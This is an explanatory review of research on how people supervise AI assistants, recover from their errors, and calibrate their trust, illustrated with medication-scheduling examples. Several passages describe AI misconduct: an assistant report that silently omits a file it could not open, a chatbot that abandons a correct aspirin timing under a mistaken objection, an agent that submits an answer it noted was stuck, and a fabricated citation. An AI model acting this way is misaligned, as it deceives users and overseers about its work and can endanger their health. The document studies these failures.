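When an assistant works alone for a long time, the user often sees only the finished product and a short report. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with a coding agent, a program that plans, writes and tests code by itself. Each of their 36 participants supervised the agent on several Python tasks. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a silent defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail.

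Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some had run only generic checks that could not reveal the fault, while others saw evidence of it but misread it. The study separately tracked whether participants fixed the defects they found.

This makes activity a poor measure of supervision. A log would show that a participant opened files and ran tests, even if the tests had nothing to do with the defect. In the 12 interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, people described similar habits in their own work. One rarely looked closely at the agent's work unless something had gone wrong. Another checked it at first but stopped once the agent seemed to be doing a good job, which is consistent with people relaxing when errors are rare. A third became careful again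 after an AI cited a nonexistent article, but that depended on noticing the false citation.

A report can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the man asks an assistant to schedule all his medicines for a month. It cannot open the file that lists his prescriptions, so it uses the ones he happened to mention, and its report doesn't say that it couldn't open the file. A careful reader could check every sentence in the report and find them all true, so his sensitivity to the problem would be close to zero from the report alone.

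To catch such an omission, people need information from outside the report, such as a record of the assistant's actions or the man's own count of his prescriptions. Researchers could test how often people catch one by withholding a needed file in some tasks and having the assistant not mention the missing file in half of its reports on those tasks. They would then count how many people open the record or ask about the file, both in these cases and when nothing is missing.

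## How well do users and assistants recover from an error?

Some participants in the survival task doubted the chatbot's ranking, questioned it and then accepted it anyway, so noticing an error is not enough to fix it. Recovery takes several more steps. After the error occurs, someone has to notice it, find the part that is wrong and offer a correction. The system then has to take up the correction, and the final result has to be right. Errors can drop out at any step, as in this invented example:

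| Step | Errors that get this far | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The error occurs | 100 | |
| The user or the assistant notices it | 60 | 60% |
| They find the part that is wrong | 50 | 83% |
| They offer a correct correction | 45 | 90% |
| The system takes it up | 36 | 80% |
| The final result is right | 33 | 92% |

The recovery rate is the share of errors that the final result no longer contains, which is 33% here. Among errors that somebody noticed, it is 33 / 60 = 55%. Both figures are useful, but a study that reports only the second can make a system look much safer than it is. In this example, better correction tools could help fix at most 27 more errors, while 40 would still go unnoticed.

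The last step needs a separate check because a system can accept a correction but damage something else, as the process experts found with the diagram assistant.

Other measures describe how hard recovery was. Turns to repair is the number of messages between the error and the right answer. Repeated corrections is the number of times a user has to repeat a correction. Abandonment is the share of noticed errors that the user gives up on fixing. Surviving errors are those still in the final result, whether or not anyone noticed them.

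The average number of turns to repair an error can mislead if it is reported without the abandonment rate. Suppose users repair half of the errors they notice in two messages each and give up on the other half after ten. The average is two messages, which looks excellent but excludes every error they gave up on. Abandonment is not always a failure, however. If a user with a sore back gives up on the chatbot and asks a pharmacist instead, he has recovered from the error, but the chat log doesn't record it.

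### Scoring a short dialogue

Suppose the man took ibuprofen at 7 a.m. and asks the chatbot when he can take his immediate-release aspirin. The chatbot answers 7.30, which is seven and a half hours too early. He replies that this seems too soon, and the chatbot insists that half an hour is enough. He then writes that he has read the gap is eight hours when the ibuprofen comes first. The chatbot apologises and agrees, but its new schedule for the day still has the aspirin at 7.30. When he points this out, the chatbot moves the aspirin to 3 p.m. and adds that the same times would apply to coated tablets. He thanks it and leaves.

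| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2 | The time of the aspirin, and the claim about coated tablets |
| Errors noticed | 1 of 2 | He questioned only the time |
| Recovery rate | 1 of 2 | The time is right at the end |
| Turns to repair | 6 messages | From his first objection to the answer of 3 p.m. |
| Repeated corrections | 1 | He had to raise the eight hours again after the chatbot had agreed |
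| Abandonment | 0 | He stayed until he had the right time |
| Surviving errors | 1 | The FDA's intervals apply only to immediate-release aspirin |

The scorer has to decide in advance how to count repeated errors and apologies. In this table, the three appearances of 7.30 count as one error, though a stricter scorer might count each one. An apology counts for nothing, because only a changed schedule helps him.

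This dialogue would count as a success on his original question, and PARADISE would count the six messages of repair only against it. Neither measure would detect the remaining error. That error is harmless unless he switches to coated tablets, so researchers should record how serious each remaining error is as well as how many there are.

### Finding the faulty step

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works towards its answer step by step. It could help users find where an answer went wrong, but ordinary traces are often hard to follow. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested traces written for users. Each step contains its goal, assumptions and result, and links to the earlier steps it depends on. When a user comments on a faulty step, the model keeps everything before it and redoes the rest.

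Eighty participants each checked four answers that Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, gave to maths word problems. Two of the answers were right and two were wrong. If participants judged an answer wrong, they wrote feedback and the model tried again.

| | Traces written for users | Ordinary traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| First answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
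| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong answers corrected after feedback, among those people | 36% | 60% |

Participants found the new traces significantly easier to use and more useful, but they did not perform better with them. Judgement and correction were both better with ordinary traces, though neither difference was significant. One possible reason is that the new traces were about three times as long.

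The correction figures leave out everyone who never recognised a mistake. If those people count as having corrected nothing, users corrected at most about 13% of the wrong answers with the new traces and 33% with the ordinary ones. This comparison is less favourable to the new traces than the published one, but Schröppel did not test it, and the mistakes may have been harder to spot in one group.

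### Grounding and the price of confirmation

People prevent many misunderstandings by checking as they talk. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described this process, called grounding, in a 1991 chapter. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a relevant reply or a repetition of the words. They continue until both believe they understand each other well enough for their purpose. A nod may be enough for a remark about the weather, but someone taking down a telephone number will usually read it back.

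*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that language models check for understanding far less often than people do and tend to carry on as if both sides already understood each other.

Confirmation takes time, as the long dialogues of the more careful train-timetable agent showed. A designer can weigh that time against the cost of a misunderstanding with a simple rule. Asking is worthwhile if:

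chance of a misunderstanding × cost of the misunderstanding > cost of asking

Suppose the chatbot could ask the man whether his aspirin is coated. The question and his answer would add two messages. If one user in ten has coated tablets, and clearing up the mistake later takes six messages, skipping the question adds an average of only 0.6 messages, so a chatbot judged only on conversation length should not ask.

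But that calculation holds only if the user notices the mistake. Someone with coated tablets who receives a confident answer has no reason to object, so he follows bad advice every day. Explicit confirmation is therefore most useful for errors that are serious and, unlike a misheard city, hard to notice.

### What clarifying questions do to the user

Grounding can show that an assistant understood the request, but not that its answer is right. Zheng and colleagues tested whether people confuse the two. They gave each of 180 participants three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half immediately.

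The researchers had prepared the three replies in advance. One met every requirement in the participant's instructions, and the other two each broke one. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be working within a week, but the faulty reply recommended one that would take two weeks. The instructions stayed on the screen, so participants could catch the error by comparing the reply with them.

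| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Right replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrong replies whose error the participant named | 38% | 30% (not significant) |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Participants who had answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. The questions reduced the time they spent, but they did not find the replies significantly less demanding to evaluate. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's, although most of them agreed that being asked questions had made them trust the reply more. The comparison between groups is better evidence of the effect on trust, because people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.

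Acceptance rose about as much for correct replies as for wrong ones, which suggests that people became more willing to accept replies in general. Some of this increase was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences, while the other group received randomly chosen options. Requests for a different option based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11%.

People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a faulty reply when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Someone who has said she wants to install the lock herself sees that the reply respects her wish, and may then feel that this part is settled without checking the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether answering the questions or the personal touch in the reply caused this.

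These results don't show that assistants should stop asking questions. The experiment fixed the number of errors in advance, so the questions could not prevent any, which is their main purpose. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to remove a quarter of the wrong replies (1 − 39/52) for people to accept no more errors than they did without questions. Good questions may well do that when a decisive fact is missing. The symptom chatbots that Breda and colleagues tested were more accurate when they interviewed the user first.

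The experiment also measured how often people noticed an error without acting on it. At the end, the researchers described each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error, and in 90% of those where they said they had only suspected that something was wrong. Some may have misremembered what they had noticed.

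### Do agents ask for help when they need it?

An agent that works alone can prevent errors by asking its user for missing facts, but only if it recognises that they are missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half on changing software and half on writing database queries. The researchers removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential facts in each task. For example, one query had to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the task didn't define "quick".

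Agents usually discover gaps in a request only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the written request. A test that only counts the questions an assistant asks after reading a vague request would therefore miss many of the gaps it would find later.

The benchmark measures the quality of questions by precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. The combined score is:

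Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent asks 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 0.80 but its precision is 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is about 0.15. The formula penalises an agent that asks many irrelevant questions as well as one that guesses without asking.

In most early results, models asked too few questions. When Opus 4.6 had all the facts, it solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for the missing facts, it solved 39% and 9%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing facts in the database tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed even after noticing a problem. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, much like the participants who suspected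 an error and left it in.

Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. These scores appear to be the percentages of tasks solved, since GPT-5.3-Codex has 4.3, which is close to its average pass rate in the original paper and far below its Ask-F1. Opus 4.6 has 38.3 in the ranking but averaged about 24 in the paper. Changes in the test or its set-up may therefore explain part of the improvement, but they are unlikely to explain a rise to nearly 80.

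A language model plays the human in the benchmark. It supplies the missing fact whenever a question addresses a listed gap, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. A real colleague might be away, misunderstand the question or give the wrong figure. The benchmark also ends once the agent gives its result, so it can't show whether people check that result less carefully after answering the agent's questions.

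### When the facts arrive one at a time

Sometimes the user supplies all the necessary facts and the model still fails to use them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete requests into pieces and giving them to the model over several turns. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Before the user mentions the melting, the model might answer three hours. Once the user mentions it, the model has to discard that answer and work out that Jay needs five.

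The researchers gave 15 models each request in three forms: as one complete message, as a list of the pieces in one message, and as a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece at a time. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on three of the six tasks:

| | Complete request | List of pieces | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
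| Database queries | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| Maths | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |

Across all models and tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when the request was split across a conversation than when it was given in full. Giving the pieces together as a list kept 95% of the original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times in each form. They measured a model's best performance by the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, best performance fell by only 16%, but unreliability more than doubled. The models could often do the task, but not consistently. They tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on those guesses.

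A follow-up test in the conference version by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring recovery. A final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, repeated all the facts and asked it to try again. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, repairing roughly 43% of the failures (17.5 / 40.9). The same model scored 90.9% when it received the list of facts in a new conversation. When a chat has gone wrong, starting a new one with all the requirements in one message is often better than making more corrections.

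Later models have improved only slightly on this test. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated it with newer models and found a drop of 33% instead of 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *ToolTurns* found a smaller decline for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. However, the requests differ at each turn and the judge is not given all the earlier evidence, so the longer conversation may not have caused the decline. Neither result covers the strongest models of late 2026.

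Researchers disagree about why models do worse when users give information over several messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. Training results support at least the claim that the models don't lack the ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models to wait or ask when facts were missing, and then to match the answers they gave when they had all the facts at once. In maths conversations, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. The paper's "recovery rate" is the share of the gap between multi-message and single-message performance that training closes, so it isn't comparable to the share of errors that users and assistants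 repair.

The simulated user in these tests supplies missing facts but does not object to bad answers. A real user might correct an early guess or give up. The scoring credits the model with its best attempt, and the conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, so the tests can't detect a model that gives the right answer and later abandons it.

### Giving way to a mistaken objection

Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the man to wait until 3 p.m. for his aspirin. He objects that a friend always waits half an hour, and the chatbot apologises and changes its answer to 7.30. The chatbot has replaced a right answer with a wrong one, even though the exchange looks like a repair, with an objection, an apology and a new answer.

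Most simple recovery rates cover only cases where the assistant's first answer was wrong, so an assistant that accepts every objection would get a perfect score. Researchers also need to measure how often the assistant keeps a right answer when the user's objection is mistaken. The two rates resemble relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) with the roles reversed, since the assistant now answers first and the user gives the advice.

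Mistaken objections may be the more common kind when a model is usually right. Take the user who doubts 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and suppose she objects whenever she has doubts. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, she makes 12 justified objections and 98 mistaken ones. Here is how three assistants might respond:

| | Never gives way | Always gives way | Usually tells the objections apart |
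|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired, of 12 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| Right answers spoiled, of 98 | 0 | 98 | 5 |
| Wrong answers at the end, of 1,000 | 20 | 106 | 16 |

The assistant that accepts every correction has a recovery rate of 100% for the errors the user noticed, but it ends up with more than five times as many wrong answers as it started with. Even an assistant that accepts every justified correction would have to reject at least 87 of the 98 mistaken ones to reduce the total number of wrong answers.

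A sound measure has to count a new error each time the assistant abandons a right answer, starting at the message where it does so. The error counts as repaired if the assistant later returns to the right answer, and as unrepaired if the conversation ends first. The test therefore has to continue after the assistant gives a right answer, and it has to score the last answer in the conversation instead of the best one.

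Sticking to an answer is not good in itself, as the chatbot in the survival task showed. An assistant should also adapt when a user has really changed a requirement. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) separates some real changes from rejected ones by inserting fixed messages into simulated conversations. In some conversations, the user proposes a change and adopts it, and in others the user decides to keep the original requirement. The correct final answer depends on that decision, so a model that always follows the latest suggestion will sometimes fail.

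A test of factual objections could use a similar design. Researchers would write justified and mistaken objections with the same tone and apparent confidence, so the assistant has to check the facts to tell them apart. For the aspirin question, the man might write "I read that it should be eight hours" after a wrong answer and "I read that it should be half an hour" after a right one.

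## How is the calibration of users' trust studied?

A user who trusts an assistant too much has little reason to object to a wrong answer, and one who trusts it too little may argue with a right one. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires about the system as a whole, or ask users how likely each answer is to be right. Only these estimates show calibration directly, because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy. When a user gives answers an 80% chance of being right, researchers can check whether about 80% of them are.

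### The most common trust questionnaire

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire on trust between people and automation that is still by far the most common in research on people and AI. Users rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. In the original data, trust and distrust were correlated at about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as two ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 ratings.

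That average can hide large differences. Someone who rates every statement 6 gets (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 ≈ 4.3, and someone who rates every statement 2 gets (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12 ≈ 3.7. Both averages suggest moderate trust. But the first person may trust a chatbot to write poems and distrust its scientific references, while the second may never have used one. Either may also have ticked the same box every time without reading the statements.

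Researchers often change "the system" to "the AI" in these statements without checking that the questionnaire still works. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. Each of their 1,485 participants watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one of which performed well and the other badly. Depending on the video, the chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

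| Video | Average trust, out of 7 | Average distrust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The scores changed as expected, but the test was easy because almost anyone would trust a chatbot less after it got the colour of the sky wrong. The results don't show whether the questionnaire could detect the difference between a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time, or how people would respond after using a system themselves.

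### Is distrust more than a lack of trust?

Scharowski and colleagues also tested whether the 12 statements measure one thing or two. They used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the data much better than a single factor, and the two scores had a correlation of −0.70. Much of that correlation comes from the contrast between good and bad systems. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video, so a researcher studying a single chatbot should expect that one score will quite often fail to predict the other.

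Trust and distrust scores also correlated differently with emotions. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings had a correlation of −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were simply trust reversed, the two correlations in each pair would be the same size. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of trust research, cites an earlier analysis of the questionnaire that also found two factors, and warns that adding reversed distrust ratings to trust ratings conflates the two.

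The main objection is that the second factor may come from the wording. All five distrust statements are negative, and people who skim or misread negative statements will answer them differently regardless of how they feel. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) points out that this has happened before with the System Usability Scale, in which half the statements are unfavourable and analysts also found two factors. Lewis and Sauro still recommended treating that scale as one measure, because usability theory gives no reason to separate favourable from unfavourable statements. *Distrust in (X)AI* considers a split more reasonable for trust, because theorists had separated trust from distrust long before anyone analysed these ratings.

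Ratings from the same 12 statements can't settle this dispute, and Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their result. Even their two-factor version missed one of their own standards for a good fit (its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.103 against a target below 0.06). They suggest testing whether high distrust predicts behaviour better than low trust does. For example, if distrust predicted which answers people check and low trust did not, the distinction would be useful whatever its origin. Until then, it makes sense to report both scores, since readers can't recover them from a combined score.

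### Scales for language models

*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presents a short trust questionnaire designed for language models. The researchers gave eight statements to 1,000 people in the US, 521 of whom had used a language model, and kept six of the statements. These formed two groups, which the researchers call "closeness" and "reliance". Closeness is the emotional side of trust. Reliance, despite its name, is measured as an attitude, namely the user's judgement that the model is competent and dependable.

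One of the statements De Duro and colleagues kept is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". It combines trust with a habit that protects against too much trust. They suspect that people responded only to the opening words. If agreement counts as trust, a careful user who always makes the final decision gets a higher reliance score for agreeing.

The two groups also overlap considerably, with a correlation of 0.77 between the factors in an early version. *Talk2AI* (2026), a longitudinal study of persuasive conversations, used the same questionnaire and found that a single factor was enough. Researchers who report closeness and reliance separately should therefore check that participants distinguished between them.

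*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) offers better evidence that emotional trust and trust in competence can differ. On its scale, users place an agent between pairs of opposite words, with 18 pairs for trust in competence and 9 for emotional trust. The two scores were also highly correlated (0.78), but emotional trust was higher when the agent had earned trust by emotional means, and trust in its competence was higher when it had earned trust by showing competence.

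A third scale, by Choung and colleagues, has 11 statements and separates "human-like trust" from trust that the system works. When *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used it, people's ratings of the system's benevolence and integrity had an estimated correlation of 0.97, which supports combining them into one score. Both parts of the scale were highly consistent internally (Cronbach's α of 0.94 and 0.95), which means the statements in each part measure much the same thing, but doesn't show that people with higher scores will accept more answers.

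### When behaviour changes but trust ratings don't

Researchers can test a trust questionnaire by correlating its ratings with behaviour. The experiment with varied explanations found a modest link between the two. Researchers can also change people's behaviour and see whether their ratings change too, as Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did in *I'm Not Sure, But…* by making an AI express doubt.

In September 2023, their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the replies were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the replies opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose the doubtful replies at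 random, so doubt did not indicate whether a reply was wrong.

| | No doubt | First-person doubt | General doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy, out of 5 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Wish to use the AI, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while general doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Belief in the AI's trustworthiness did not change significantly in either group, so a study that measured only that belief would have found no significant effect from either kind of doubt.

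People's wish to use the AI did fall when it expressed doubt in the first person. This rating was therefore the more sensitive of the two, but it is a bad target for designers because the phrase that helped people most also made them least keen to use the product. A company that tested phrases by their effect on future use would probably drop that phrase.

Random doubt improved accuracy, which an exploratory analysis attributes to people accepting fewer wrong answers. People who saw first-person doubt did about as well on replies without it (74%) as on replies with it (76%), so an occasional expression of doubt may have made them more careful throughout. They also reported searching the internet more often for replies that expressed doubt (34%) than for the others (23%).

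The benefit depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If the system were nearly always right, random doubt would mostly make people check correct answers, and might lead some to reject them. Even in this experiment, random doubt only brought people back to about the accuracy of those who had no AI. By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

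### Estimating the chance that an answer is right

Confidence elicitation measures trust one answer at a time. After each answer, the user estimates the chance that it is right, from 0% to 100%, and the researcher compares these estimates with which answers were right. The researcher can then separate calibration from discrimination, which is whether the user gives higher estimates to right answers than to wrong ones.

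Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about medicines and gets seven right. One user is 70% confident in every answer. Another is 90% confident in each right answer and 23% confident in each wrong one. Both users' confidence averages about 70%, which matches the chatbot's accuracy, but only the second user can tell which three answers to check with a pharmacist.

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by the user's confidence, compare confidence with accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

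ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence in group − share of right answers in group|

They measure discrimination with the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, as Fernandes and colleagues did for people's confidence in their own answers.

| User's estimates | Average confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 90% for right answers, 23% for wrong ones | 70% | 0.14 | 1 | 0.02 |
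| 90% every time | 90% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has the best ECE. The user who separates them perfectly has an ECE of 0.14 because her estimates are too cautious. All the answers she rates at 90% are right, and all those she rates at 23% are wrong. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it rewards both calibration and discrimination. Lower scores are better, and the user who separates the answers perfectly has by far the lowest.

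A notice about the chatbot's average accuracy, like a general warning, could lower the stated confidence of the user who always says 90% to 70%. This would remove his calibration error but would not show him which answers to check.

### What models know and what users think they know

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers serve as its confidence estimates, but chatbots don't normally show them to users. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's estimates with users' estimates for the same answers.

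The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

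The experiments showed two gaps. One was a calibration gap, meaning that users' estimates of the models' accuracy matched actual accuracy much less closely than the models' own estimates did. On the multiple-choice questions, users mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, users' expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.29, and it was practically the same whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

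The discrimination gap was that the models' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while users did only slightly better than chance:

| | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The calibration gap depends more on the choice of questions than the discrimination gap does. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover each model's whole range of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would look overconfident, even if that expectation was reasonable. The same mistake would not lower the participant's AUC, because raising every estimate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so the discrimination gap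 is the stronger finding.

A second set of experiments compared long explanations, short explanations, and answers given with only a statement of certainty, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

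The wording of the explanations also had a strong effect on people's estimates, and this effect could be useful. Estimates were lowest when the model wrote that it was not sure, higher when it was "somewhat sure" and highest when it was "sure". Both gaps were smaller when Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence. This was a simulation using existing answers, so it does not show how people would respond to a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

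Although wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, it did not make their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. People could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to correct it. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing which answers are doubtful would be more useful to someone who could look them up or ask an expert.

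### The same words in different settings

Matching a system's wording to its confidence works only if people understand the wording consistently. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The rate was 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", even though it sounds almost the same as "I'm pretty sure it's".

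Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, tested whether the setting changes how people respond to the same phrase. Participants in a trivia game saw a question and the first words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could either rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look up the answer later and score nothing. Each experiment had 50 participants, and the phrases came from models dating to 2023 or earlier.

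One experiment compared two agents that both used moderate phrases such as "I think it's...". The confident agent also used strong phrases such as "I'm certain", while the hesitant agent also used weak ones such as "I'm not sure". People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident agent and 57.4% with the hesitant agent, according to the results table (the text gives 49% and 54%). The moderate phrases seem to have sounded less confident alongside strong phrases than alongside weak ones, an effect that a designer would miss by testing each phrase separately.

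The subject also made a difference:

| Strength of the phrase | Maths | Algebra | Philosophy | Religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Weak | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of computers as good at calculation. The experiment can't show whether that expectation is sensible for a language model, because it measured how often people relied on the agent and not whether they were right to do so.

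The best-known result of this work, on friendliness, is easy to misread. According to the abstract of the published version (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which covers nine studies with 450 participants, phrases like "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and, in turn, rely on it 30% more. The detailed results in the 2024 version show a much smaller effect, with greetings raising reliance by 1.68% on average and "I'm happy to help!" raising it by 2.87%.

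The 30% in the 2024 version is a difference between groups of participants. Those who found the greeting agent much more competent than the plain one relied on it far more than those whose opinion of it had fallen. This shows that perceived competence and reliance are correlated, but the greeting can't explain most of the difference between the groups, since all of the participants saw greetings.

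Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and Hao (2026) studied AI support for people choosing someone to work with, and found that views of the AI's intellectual abilities, rather than its social ones, predicted greater reliance. However, the warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested increased agreement with wrong answers, though the size of the increase is very uncertain. A friendly manner may therefore lead to overreliance mainly when it makes an assistant seem more capable.

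### Following trust over time

A single rating can't show how trust changes as a user sees more right and wrong answers, so researchers give people a long series of questions, tell them after each one whether the system was right, and ask for a new rating before the next. They can also put the same errors early in the series for some people and late for others.

The timing of the final rating can easily distort the result. Suppose a user's confidence starts at 80% and moves a fifth of the way towards 100% after each right answer and towards 0% after each wrong one. The system gets three of 20 questions wrong, so its accuracy is 85%.

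| User's confidence | Errors on questions 3 to 5 | Errors on questions 16 to 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the errors | 87% | 99% |
| Just after the errors | 45% | 51% |
| Two right answers later | 65% | 69% |
| After question 20 | 98% | 69% |

The user in this example reacts the same way to every error but has less time to recover from the late ones. A researcher who asked about confidence only at the end would therefore conclude that late errors do much more harm. A fair comparison needs the same number of right answers after the errors in both conditions. Recovery is also a different goal from calibration, since after the early errors the user's confidence recovers to 98%, well above the system's accuracy.

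Real users may react differently to early and late errors, because first impressions can last. Zhou and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one of them in *Relying on the Unreliable*, in which an overconfident system led people to make poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after its stated confidence had become accurate. People can also overreact to a mistake. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) cites an experiment published in 2015 in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even though it did better than the human alternative. These experiments don't measure how quickly users of today's assistants regain trust after an error.

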